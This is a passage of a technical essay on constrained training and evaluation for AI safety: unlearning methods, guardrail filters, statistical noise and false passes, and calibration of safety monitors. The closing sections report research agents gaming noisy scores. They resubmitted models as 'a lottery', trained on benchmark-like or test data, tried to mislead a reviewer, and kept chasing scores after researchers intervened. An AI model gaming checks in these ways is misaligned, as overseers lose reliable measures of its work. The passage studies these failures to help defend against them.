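| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.013 | 0.960 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.034 | 0.933 | 0.670 |

PDU had the highest forget success of the six methods on all four models, and the best or second-best utility. But the other five all used a fixed trade-off weight of 1, so part of the advantage may come from comparing an adaptive weight with an untuned one. PDU's forgetting also went well past the level of a model never trained on the authors. Forgetting was the target score and had no limit, so training kept increasing it.

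The results were worse on MUSE-News, a set of BBC articles, where performance is measured by ROUGE, the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. With PDU, retain ROUGE on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.555 to 0.397, a loss of 28%. All four rival methods had higher retain ROUGE, between 0.455 and 0.516, though none forgot as much. On Llama 2 13B, PDU's retain ROUGE rose slightly, from 0.430 to 0.452.

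### Why a cap on loss doesn't protect a benchmark score

The algorithm could have held its cap even though ROUGE fell, because the cap applied to a different quantity. Imagine 100 questions with two possible answers each. At first the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all 100 right, with an average loss of 0.51. After training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 70 questions and 0.3 on the other 30. Accuracy has dropped from 100% to 70%, but the average loss has fallen to 0.43, which satisfies any cap that the model met at the start.

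In an average loss, small improvements on many questions can offset much worse results on a few, while accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. ROUGE is even less closely tied to the loss because it scores a whole generated answer, and one wrong word early on can throw off the rest. The benchmark may also test things that the retain text does not cover. A cap on training loss is therefore useful for steering training, but whoever sets it still has to measure performance on the benchmark.

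### Constraining the forgetting instead

*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) swaps the roles of the two losses, minimising the retain loss subject to the forget loss reaching a chosen threshold. The stated aim is to forget enough but no more than necessary. The multiplier now weights the forgetting, rising while the forget loss is below its threshold and falling once it is above. If the multiplier reaches zero, the forgetting step switches off and training only repairs the retained knowledge.

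The choice of which metric to constrain decides which one ends at its limit. In the worked example, a threshold of 67% on retain accuracy gives a safety score of 75 and leaves retain accuracy at exactly 67%. If the researcher instead requires a safety score of 60 and maximises retain accuracy, the best strength is 0.37, which gives a safety score of exactly 60 and retain accuracy of 68.4%. It makes sense to constrain the metric for which someone can say how much is enough. For example, the score expected from guessing is a natural stopping point for hazardous multiple-choice questions.

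SAUL combines the augmented Lagrangian with two other techniques. It calculates both losses at slightly altered weights, so that small later changes are less likely to bring the forgotten material back, and it keeps separate running statistics for the forgetting and retaining steps. The main TOFU test required Llama 3.2 1B to forget 1% of the data. SAUL cut the model's ROUGE score on the forgotten questions from 0.87 to 0.02. Another language model judged the answers to three sets of questions that the model was supposed to retain, and the combined score fell from 81.9 to 72.8. Without the multiplier, it fell to 57.3. Adding a multiplier to three rival methods raised their combined scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

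Choi and colleagues also ran PDU on this test. The resulting model kept a combined score of 66.2 but still correctly answered 8.3% of the questions it was meant to forget. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, SAUL and PDU scored almost the same (76.9 and 77.1), while a competing method with an added multiplier scored 82.0. These results are stronger evidence for using multipliers in general than for constraining one side rather than the other.

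On WMDP, SAUL reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 26.8% on biology and 25.1% on cybersecurity, which is close to guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.2%, so the result would have failed a guardrail that allowed a drop of at most three points. SAUL had no such guardrail because it maximised retained knowledge, which could still end up lower than it started.

The thresholds were hard to choose. Choi and colleagues wanted a forget ROUGE of about 0.03 on TOFU, but the constraint applied to a loss, so they searched for a loss threshold that produced that ROUGE. They settled on 10 for SAUL on TOFU, 55 on MUSE's Harry Potter books, 40 on its news articles and 0.0015 on WMDP, where the loss was on another scale. A threshold is easier to set than a penalty weight only if it is in units that someone understands; otherwise it also has to be found by trial and error.

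The conversion can also miss the target. On the Harry Potter books, the target score on forgotten knowledge was about 5, but SAUL ended at 0.77. A model that had never read the books scores 28.9. Retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 48.3, and some of that loss may have come from forgetting more than the target required.

### When the retained data resembles the forgotten data

Both approaches treat the retained data as a single set, although forgetting tends to hurt performance mainly on the data most similar to what is forgotten. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the retained data into two sets. In one experiment, an image classifier had to forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish formed the *adjacent* set, and the remaining 95 classes formed the *remote* set.

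In their first stage, Cheng and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian to raise the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the remote set at its original value. They deliberately leave the adjacent set out of the constraint. When they included it, the classifier still recognised 7% of its aquarium-fish training images, and its test accuracy on other fish was lower than with the full method.

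The second stage repairs accuracy on the adjacent set. It calculates the change in weights that would most improve accuracy on the other fish, then removes the parts of that change that would affect the loss on aquarium fish or the remote set. For small enough steps, those two losses hardly change.

At first, the average loss on aquarium fish held steady, as intended, but the classifier began to recognise them again. Its loss had dropped almost to zero on some images and risen on others, leaving the average unchanged, as in the two-answer example above. Cheng and colleagues therefore constrained the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after, match them by rank, and penalise the squared differences. The penalty reduced test accuracy on aquarium fish from 14.3% to 2.3%, but it also reduced accuracy on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%.

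| Test accuracy (%) | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| DELETE, a rival method | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |

DELETE destroyed nearly all of the model's knowledge of fish. But other fish make up only four of the 99 retained classes, so average retain accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, with about three points of that drop due to the other fish. The two-stage method's average was 81.0%. A separate guardrail on the adjacent set would catch such a loss.

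The approach also worked on text. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then had it unlearn those labels. The share of toxic test sentences about this group that it labelled normal fell from 78.1% to 14.3%. Accuracy on harmless sentences about the same group fell from 95.5% to 85.9%, and accuracy on other sentences barely changed. The method worked less well on photographs of faces, where test accuracy on the forgotten group fell only to 25.5% and accuracy on the adjacent group fell from 89.9% to 75.1%.

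The results depended little on the penalty coefficient. Changing it from 5 to 20 in the fish experiment moved test accuracy by less than a point on all three groups. The remote classes still lost four points of test accuracy, even though the first stage had tied their training loss to its original value. A constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues also caution.

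### Multipliers and filters compared

| | Filter | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardrail must provide | A measurement or a verdict | A gradient, or a stand-in that has one |
| Evaluations | One full test per candidate | One small batch per training step |
| Effect of a chance error | Can reverse a verdict | Nudges the weight |
| Can a violation buy target score? | Not if the measurement is right | Yes, until λ has settled |

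Multiplier methods use losses because they need a gradient. Accuracy counts correct answers, and a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. One way around this is to use the loss for the model step and the measured accuracy for the multiplier step, which needs only a value. The threshold can then be in the units people care about, but this requires running the accuracy test periodically during training.

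The amount of evaluation each approach needs is hard to compare directly. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on 700 capability items, and rejecting a method wasted its half hour of training. A multiplier adjusts the balance between two losses during training, so far fewer runs should end in rejection. But it can only adjust that balance within one method, whereas a filter can compare methods that have nothing in common.

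A filter relies on a single measurement, so it is more sensitive to noise than a multiplier, which adds up the shortfalls from hundreds of batches so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors that are always in the same direction don't cancel, so if the retain batches come from text that the model has memorised, its loss on them will look acceptable throughout and λ will stay too low.

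The last row of the table is the strongest argument against relying on a multiplier alone. At step 5 of the run above, λ was only 4.7, and the model had 84.4 points of safety with a retain accuracy of 65.6%. With λ that low, the penalty for violating the threshold was smaller than the benefit, and the method does not prevent someone from ending the run there.

### A penalty inside and a filter outside

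The two kinds of enforcement work well together. A penalty or multiplier steers each training run towards the threshold, and a filter then tests the finished model on the benchmark itself. In the 20-step run, a researcher could save the model after every step, apply the filter to each one and keep the best that passes. With exact measurements, that would be the model from step 14, with a safety score of 74.98 and a retain accuracy of 67.003%. The swings do no harm here because they produce candidates on both sides of the threshold.

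The agents in the Anthropic study arrived at this combination without being told to. Chen and colleagues imposed only a capability check as a filter, yet 63% of the methods included a term to preserve capability, the most common add-on. The second most common, adjusting the model's internal activations directly, appeared in 24%. Some of the capability terms penalised the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved.

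A KL penalty limits all drift, including the drift that safety training is supposed to cause, and it isn't tied to a threshold. An agent can compensate for the missing threshold by raising the penalty weight and retraining when its method fails the check, and trying a lower weight when it passes. This works like the multiplier update, except that each step takes a whole training run and uses only a pass/fail result.

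A follow-up experiment on sycophancy shows how much this kind of penalty can matter. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain fine-tuning on example answers, the best passing method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Also allowing a KL term that ties the model to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Not all of the gain came from preserving capability, because the agents could also use the KL term to teach the model to give the same answer whatever the user believed. Each condition was run only once.

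The outer filter is still necessary because the penalty used in training acts on a loss, while the threshold is usually set on a different metric. For example, suppose a rule allowed retain ROUGE on MUSE-News to fall by at most 5% of its original value, similar to the limit Deeb and Roger set on accuracy. PDU's Llama 2 7B model would have failed that rule whatever its retain loss.

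## How noise lets failing candidates pass

A filter on finished models uses measured scores, which noise can push above or below the true values. The filter can therefore reject a model that truly meets the threshold. It can also accept one whose true guardrail value is below the threshold, an error called a *false pass*. One can calculate how often a given candidate will pass, and what happens when a search picks its winner from many candidates.

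### One candidate

Suppose each model in the worked example answers 200 questions, and the point-estimate rule passes any measured accuracy of at least 67%. Measured accuracies form roughly a normal curve around the true value R, so

chance of passing = Φ((R − t)/SE),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For a model exactly on the line, this gives the familiar 50%. A model with a true retain accuracy of 64% has a safety score of about 91. Its standard error is 3.4 points, so the three-point shortfall is only 0.88 standard errors, and the model passes about one time in five.

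| Strength s | Safety score S | True retain accuracy (%) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 43.75 | 69.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 67 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 84 | 65.7 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 91 | 64.1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 62.3 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 60.3 | 3% |
| 1 | 100 | 58 | 0.5% |

The rule also rejects the untrained model nearly one time in five.

A false pass doesn't look like a narrow escape. If z is the shortfall in standard errors and φ is the height of the normal curve, the measured value of a model that passes is too high by an average of

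SE × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

For the model at 64%, this comes to 4.9 points. It therefore averages 68.9% in the tests it passes, which looks like almost two points of slack. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that revise themselves and keep whatever scores better. If a revision makes the system worse by one standard error and is still accepted, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the harmful change appears in the log as a gain of about half a standard error.

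Eckman, Henderson and Shashaani (2023), in *Stochastic Constraints*, object that a pass/fail verdict alone doesn't show how far a solution is from the threshold or how uncertain that distance is. They propose reporting the signed distance with a confidence interval. They calculate the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples at random from the existing measurements and recalculating the distance each time. For the model that scored 68.9%, the interval would extend well below the threshold.

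### A hundred candidates

Suppose a search tries 100 strengths, from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and tests each model on its own 200 questions. To keep the example simple, the search measures safety exactly. About 36 of the 50 feasible candidates pass, and so do about 9 of the 50 infeasible ones, so four out of five candidates that pass are feasible.

The winner is almost never feasible. Every infeasible candidate has a higher safety score than every feasible one, so a feasible candidate can win only if all 50 infeasible ones fail, and the chance of that is below one in 10,000. The median winner has a strength of 0.80, a safety score of 96 and a true retain accuracy of 62.3%. In nine searches out of ten, the winner's true accuracy is between about 59% and 65%.

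Trying more candidates with the same test makes this worse:

| Candidates, evenly spaced | Typical winner's strength | Safety score | True retain accuracy (%) | Chance that the winner is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 84 | 65.7 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 96 | 62.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 99.5 | 59.6 | over 99.9% |

A model at full strength has a 0.5% chance of passing, but a search with 1,000 candidates includes dozens of models nearly that strong. An agent could deliberately get the same advantage by resubmitting one model until it passed.

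The typical winner of the 100-candidate search has a measured accuracy of about 68.6%, but the same model should score about 62.3% on 200 new questions. This drop is *regression to the mean*. The model passed the original test only because its score was lucky, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on new questions.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, found similar selection in engineering problems. They trained models to predict whether a design would meet a constraint, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction of a pipe network, and added a safety margin large enough to cover the prediction error for about 90% of random designs. An optimiser then looked for the best design that the prediction and margin allowed. Between 35% and 49% of the designs it returned still violated the true constraint, almost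 the same share as with no margin. In one run, the margin covered the error for only 17% of the returned designs.

Thind and colleagues tested whether the predictions were simply poor near the boundary, where the returned designs tend to lie, by checking random designs equally close to it. In almost every run, the margin covered the random designs more often than the returned ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. The optimiser had selected designs for which the prediction was too favourable. When a strong penalty kept the optimiser away from the boundary, the margin covered every returned design in 28 of 30 runs. These errors came from a fixed predictor rather than a lucky draw of questions, but selection exploits both in the same way.

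### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because a high estimate is partly a sign of good luck.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, entirely through luck. This gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value is smaller when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the average gap at 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, not 0.22 as first printed, and at 0.07 when they are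 three standard errors apart. A search whose late candidates are minor variations on one method is close to the worst case, in which all the true values are equal.

A statistician's blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice, even though the estimate itself shouldn't be trusted. With a guardrail, the choice itself can be wrong, because noise can inflate the guardrail metric and lead the search to pick a candidate that the threshold should have excluded. In a real search the target score is noisy too, so the winner is likely to be both less safe and less capable than it looks.

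The bias depends on the test and the number of candidates. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes a search that compares 1,000 candidates on one set of a million random scenarios. It says the winner's measured feasibility still needs a correction for the number of candidates. Among 1,000 equally good candidates with independent errors, the luckiest one's score is about 3.2 standard errors too high. That is at most 0.16 percentage points with a million scenarios, but nearly 11 points with 200 questions and an accuracy of 67%.

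### Where the errors come from

Retesting a winner corrects only the errors that the new test resamples. At least four kinds of chance error can affect a guardrail score, and each takes a different kind of repetition to detect.

| Source of error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Which questions the tester drew | New questions, or a calculation from the spread of scores across the old ones |
| Which answers the model happened to give | Running the same model on the same questions again |
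| How the grader scored the answers | Grading the same answers again |
| How training happened to turn out | Training again with a different random seed |

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the luck of the questions with a standard identity:

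total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

For example, suppose a model always gets 60% of questions right, always gets 26% wrong and has an even chance on the other 14%. Its accuracy is 67%. The within-question variance is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035, out of a total of 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221. On a 200-question test, randomness in the answers contributes a standard error of 1.3 points and the choice of questions contributes 3.1 points, for a combined standard error of 3.3 points. A tester who ran the model ten times on the same questions would see scores vary by about 1.3 points and might conclude the measurement was quite precise. Wang warns that rerunning a fixed set of questions never reveals the error from the choice of questions.

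The balance often changes in a paired comparison, because much of the question error cancels but the randomness in the answers does not. Across many pairs of models and benchmarks, Wang found that the answers usually contributed more noise to the difference in scores than the questions did. Averaging several answers per question can therefore help a lot when a guardrail limits how far the score may fall below the untrained model's. It helps less when the models answer with little randomness. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, the questions contributed more of the noise at a low randomness setting, and the answers contributed more at a high one.

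Averaging doesn't remove all of this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on mathematics competition problems, averaged over 32 answers per problem. When the researchers repeated the tests on unchanged models with different random seeds, the scores still had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

When the grader is a language model, as in many tests of refusal, it adds its own variation to the score. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, had a language model judge the same outputs ten times, and the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.05. The result comes from a different field, but it is a reason to check the grader before trusting a pass as narrow as the 72B winner's.

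Training is also random, because the starting values and the order of the data vary between runs. Estimates of this noise differ widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error on its 1,000-question benchmark. *Consensus as Privileged Context* found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three training runs. A researcher therefore has to measure training noise for the method at hand. Retraining a large model several times takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of a single run.

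Training luck counts as an error when the candidate is a method that others will apply again, because the luck does not carry over to new runs. It is not an error when the candidate is a particular trained model, since that model keeps whatever quality the lucky run gave it. A search that trains each method once and keeps the best result may have found a lucky model instead of a good method.

### One question set for every candidate

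In the calculation with 100 candidates, each candidate had its own questions. Most searches test every candidate on the same questions, as Chen and colleagues did with their 300 MMLU questions. If the shared questions happen to be easy, every score is too high by a similar amount, and testing more candidates doesn't average out the error.

Suppose any two candidates in the worked example disagree on about 10% of the questions. Then a score's standard error of 3.3 points consists of about 2.9 points that all candidates share and 1.6 that belong to the candidate alone. (The squares add up, not the numbers themselves.) The outcome of the 100-candidate search now depends heavily on a single draw of questions:

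| The 200 shared questions | Typical winner's strength | Safety score | True retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too hard | 0.41 | 65 | 68.0 |
| Representative | 0.63 | 86 | 65.2 |
| 3 points too easy | 0.79 | 96 | 62.5 |

When the shared questions are representative, the winner is closer to the threshold than when each candidate had its own questions, because luck varies less between candidates. Its retain accuracy is still almost two points short. When the shared questions are easy, the search in effect applies a threshold of 64%, and retesting the winner on the same questions would repeat the error.

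A rule that limits how far a candidate can score below the untrained model on the same questions removes most of the error the two scores share. If the questions are three points too easy, the untrained model also scores about three points higher, and the threshold rises with its score.

Such comparisons don't protect against candidates that come to fit the particular questions. Hu and Tang measured this in a pre-registered study, writing down their hypotheses before they began. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions that the search had never used, but with 256 the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The failure examples that guided the rewriting came from separate questions,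 so the gap arose from selection alone.

Reported gains were just as misleading when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model from an instruction that already worked well. In the four runs they had planned, the average reported gains from searches with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, also overstated gains. On one task, its score on 16 validation questions rose by 38.8 points, about twice the real gain of 19.2.

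These searches selected for the highest score, whereas a guardrail requires only a pass, so the pressure to fit guardrail questions should be weaker, but it still exists. Among candidates with high safety scores, the guardrail keeps those whose capability losses happen not to be covered by its questions. A method that destroys knowledge in a subject that the 300 MMLU questions barely cover will pass every time, and agents that copy successful methods will spread it.

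Hu and Tang tried changing the questions for every round in one setting and found no improvement in the final result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) leave the search alone and change what it reports. Their method freezes the shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions, using one part to choose among the finalists and the other to score the choice. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this could change whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

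### Monitors with a false alarm budget

A safety monitor has the same problem in a simpler form. It gives each action of an AI system a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above a cut-off. False alarms waste reviewers' time, so the operator might allow them on at most 5% of harmless actions. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms, so the best cut-off is the one where the false alarm rate reaches 5%. The catch rate is the target score, and the false alarm rate is the guardrail metric.

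In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) study classifiers that must keep one type of error below a limit while making as few errors of the other type as possible. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 examples from two equally common classes. On each data set they chose the lowest cut-off that kept the measured false alarm rate within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate within 5%.

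Tong and colleagues also tried cross-validation. They split the harmless examples into five parts, measured the false alarm rate on each and averaged the results, but again only about half of the classifiers met the limit. Both procedures push the estimated rate right up to the limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it. More data would make the typical overshoot smaller, but about half of the classifiers would still exceed the limit.

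Their remedy sets the cut-off by rank:

1. Train the classifier without using n of the harmless examples.
2. Score those n examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off, where k is the smallest rank that keeps the chance of breaking the limit at or below a tolerance δ.

To find that chance, call the limit α and let q be the cut-off at which the true false alarm rate is exactly α. A random harmless example scores below q with probability 1 − α. The chosen cut-off is too low only if the k-th lowest score falls below q, which means that at least k of the n examples scored below q. For scores without ties, the chance of this is a sum of binomial probabilities:

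chance of breaking the limit = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The formula holds for any distribution of scores, so it works for any classifier that produces them.

The safest available choice is k = n, which puts the cut-off at the highest of the n scores. It fails only if all n examples scored below q, and the chance of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this gives

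0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless examples. With 58, the chance of breaking the limit is 5.1%. For a 1% limit, the operator needs 299.

At these minimums, the guarantee is possible only if the monitor raises no false alarms on the held-out examples, which makes it very cautious. With 200 examples, the rule allows four false alarms, a measured rate of 2%. With 2,000, it allows 83, or about 4.2%. The operator leaves part of the false-alarm budget unused, and accepts a lower catch rate, to be confident that the true rate is within the limit.

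A limit on missed attacks is harder to guarantee than a limit on false alarms, because it requires held-out examples of attacks, which are scarcer than harmless ones. Tong and colleagues had a similar shortage in data on mass killings by governments. Only 60 of the 6,365 records came before such a killing. Holding out half of those gives 30 examples, which is too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

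The guarantee also assumes that the held-out examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the monitor will be used on. A monitor calibrated on short conversations could exceed its limit on long ones. The guarantee covers a single classifier, fixed before the operator runs it on the held-out examples. If an operator calibrates 100 monitors this way, about five will exceed the limit. Those five have cut-offs that are too low, which also makes them catch more, so choosing the monitor with the highest catch rate favours them.

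### Feasible to within the noise

A better search algorithm can't remove the problem either, though it can keep the violation small. In *A Noise Tolerant SQP Algorithm for Inequality Constrained Optimization*, Oztoprak and Byrd (2026) adapt sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for problems with smooth constraints. At each step, the method replaces the objective with a simple curve and the constraints with straight lines, solves this easier problem and moves towards the answer. Noise can make the straight-line constraints impossible to satisfy together, or make a good step look bad, so they loosen both the constraints and the test for accepting a step.

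If no measurement is ever wrong by more than ε, the search provably keeps returning to points where the constraint violation that a nearby step could still remove is at most proportional to √ε. This limit improves to one proportional to ε if the Lagrange multipliers, or shadow prices, stay bounded. In tests on small problems, the search usually reached its final quality within about 100 of its 1,000 iterations, and after that the solution mostly changed by amounts similar in size to the noise.

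The number of test questions needed to reduce the violation depends on whether it is proportional to ε or √ε. Four times as many questions halve the noise ε, which also halves the violation if it is proportional to ε. If the violation is proportional to √ε, halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

The error in test scores has no tight bound like ε, because a very lucky draw is always possible, so the theorem is only a guide for searches over language models. But on a 200-question test, two standard errors are almost seven points, so a search for a model with a true accuracy of at least 67% must require a measured accuracy well above that.

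## Agents that resubmit until the score is lucky

A search can get a false pass by scoring many candidates once each, and an agent can get one from a single candidate by submitting it repeatedly. In the worked example, a 200-question test passes the model at strength 0.7 about one time in five. If each scoring passes a model with probability p and the scorings are independent, then

chance of at least one pass in k scorings = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

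For ten scorings at p = 0.2, this is about 89%.

| Strength s | True retain accuracy (%) | 1 scoring | 10 scorings | 50 scorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65.7 | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 64.1 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 62.3 | 9% | 59% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 60.3 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 1 | 58 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

Resubmitting and keeping the best result also inflates the target score, but more slowly. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of fifty is 2.2. A pass rule is easier to exploit because one lucky verdict turns a score of zero into the full target score.

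### When a second scoring is a new draw

Many tests don't give an independent score each time a model is submitted. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a fixed set of MMLU questions and counted an answer as correct if the model rated the right letter above the other three. Nothing in that procedure is random, so submitting the same weights again should return the same score.

If the model samples its answers or a language model grades them, a second scoring on the same questions can differ from the first, but the error from the choice of questions stays the same. With the earlier example's 3.1 points of error from the questions and 1.3 from the answers, ten scorings on the same questions raise the chance of a pass at s = 0.7 from 20% to about 39%, well short of the 89% that ten independent scorings would give. A tester who draws new questions for every submission, to stop a search from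 fitting one set, makes resubmission much more effective.

If an agent retrains with new random seeds until a model passes, one passing score can't show whether that model is better than the earlier ones or passed by luck.

Chance has a large effect on Petri audit results because language models both improvise the conversations and rate them. The best 72B submission that failed on over-refusal alone had a measured average rating of 1.034. If that was its true average, a completely fresh audit would have passed it roughly three times in ten, and five fresh audits would have given it about an 83% chance of at least one pass.

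### Reruns in the Anthropic study

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating after each run. A monitoring model read every agent's full record, including its reasoning, in chunks and rated each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat the agent carried out). Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious records in full. Failed attempts to cheat also counted.

Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent simply reran the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals. (Some attempts fell into more than one category.)

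Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the reported method for any failure.

The reruns were worth trying because the safety tests were small. A benchmark needed only 25 separately graded items to qualify, and the average one had about 200. With 25 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is 10 points. The checks before training also targeted other kinds of cheating. They covered a method's code, its data and the accuracy of its written description, all of which can pass when an agent reruns an honest method.

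The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring.

### The Arcadia Impact runs

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, found more of this behaviour in 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on one task, typically for about 16 hours, and made a couple of hundred submissions. Every submission received a held-out test score and a place on a shared leaderboard. The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its current goal. A judge model then rated how well the goal and the agent's behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

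One task was to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. The score was accuracy on held-out data, subject to a lower bound on coherence, so the task had the same form as the worked example. Scores on the leaderboard rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had decided the held-out score was mostly noise and had then submitted at least ten near-duplicates in a row to exploit it.

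In another task, agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and language models judged the result. The agents soon worked out that the judges' scores were noisy, and all of them eventually resubmitted the same text in a loop. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers stepped in and asked for real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions had much the same result. The researchers acknowledge that assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

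Competition also seems to have mattered. An agent that restarted with a fresh memory stopped resubmitting and collected new evidence from a forum, but went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. In a third task, about backdoors that survive further training, the score reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents then designed their own harder tests, and the researchers considered this the most successful run.

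In all the reruns that Arcadia Impact and Chen and colleagues describe, the agents were trying to get a higher target score. Neither account reports an agent resubmitting a candidate to get it past a guardrail, so applying the arithmetic above to guardrail verdicts is an inference. Agents certainly have an incentive to resubmit, but an agent with a failing candidate can also lower the method's strength. That will often be quicker, since at s = 0.9 the first lucky pass takes 38 independent scorings on average.

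### Lucky scores in other research agents

An agent that never resubmits can still benefit from luck if it controls its own test. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that enter machine learning competitions and are ranked against human competitors. When the agents split the data and reported their own scores, their average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so the extra two days of search didn't help. With one fixed split, hidden labels and a separate set for the final choice, their average percentile rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

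Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stagnation mainly to noise, including lucky splits that let weaker solutions survive. Choosing the final solution using data from the search worked almost as well as using unseen data, which suggests the agents had not memorised the test. The hidden evaluation also protected against scoring bugs and inflated reports, so not all of the gain came from removing luck.

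Instructions alone may not be enough. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), strict validation guidelines in the prompt slightly improved the solutions agents picked, but made the best available solution worse.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small model for a particular benchmark. The agents could run that benchmark as they worked, and the rules did not forbid them from keeping whichever version scored best. One of the seven benchmarks was AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, on which the leading agent's models averaged 5%. The standard error of such a score is about 4 percentage points, so an agent that picks the highest scorer from several versions is choosing partly by luck.

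Rank and colleagues document other kinds of cheating. They found 23 cases of contamination, mostly training on test questions or close copies of them, and one agent submitted a ready-made model as its own. Scores also varied a lot between runs. Over three runs, GPT-5.2's models averaged 52.5% on a function-calling benchmark, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Newer agents do better overall. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own trained version.

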